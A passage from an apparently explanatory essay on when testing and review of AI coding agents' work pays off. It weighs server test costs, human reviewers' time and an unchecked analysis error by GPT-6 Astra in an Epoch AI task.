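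The value of testing early depends on what happens after a failure. In the leap-year example, the tests correctly flag about 18% of all fixes as wrong. If a failure on the server only sends the agent back to work at a cost of 50 cents, testing early saves 9 cents per task but costs 14. If the failure also interrupts a developer for five minutes, which costs $5, testing early saves about 99 cents per task.

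The experiment by Lin and colleagues fits this view, since the commercial agents resolved only slightly fewer bugs when tests were banned. Such a ban would do even less harm in a project whose own server catches the failures.

Human review can make an agent's review redundant in the same way. If a colleague has to read every change anyway, to learn how the program works or because company rules require it, catching an obvious mistake takes them only a few extra seconds. An evaluator agent that finds only obvious mistakes is poor value in that case, even at 25 cents.

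But review by METR's maintainers was also cheap only for the contributor. The maintainers needed 2.5 reviews for each fix they would merge, and their decisions were inconsistent, rejecting a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. Leaving errors for reviewers to find saves money when they have plenty of time, but otherwise only shifts the cost to them.

Much of agents' work has no test server or reviewer to check it. In the Epoch AI task described earlier, GPT-6 Astra mistook an effect of its own token limit for a finding about other models, and there was no automated test to catch the mistake. The next check was a staff member reading the report, who would have had to open the raw outputs to notice it.
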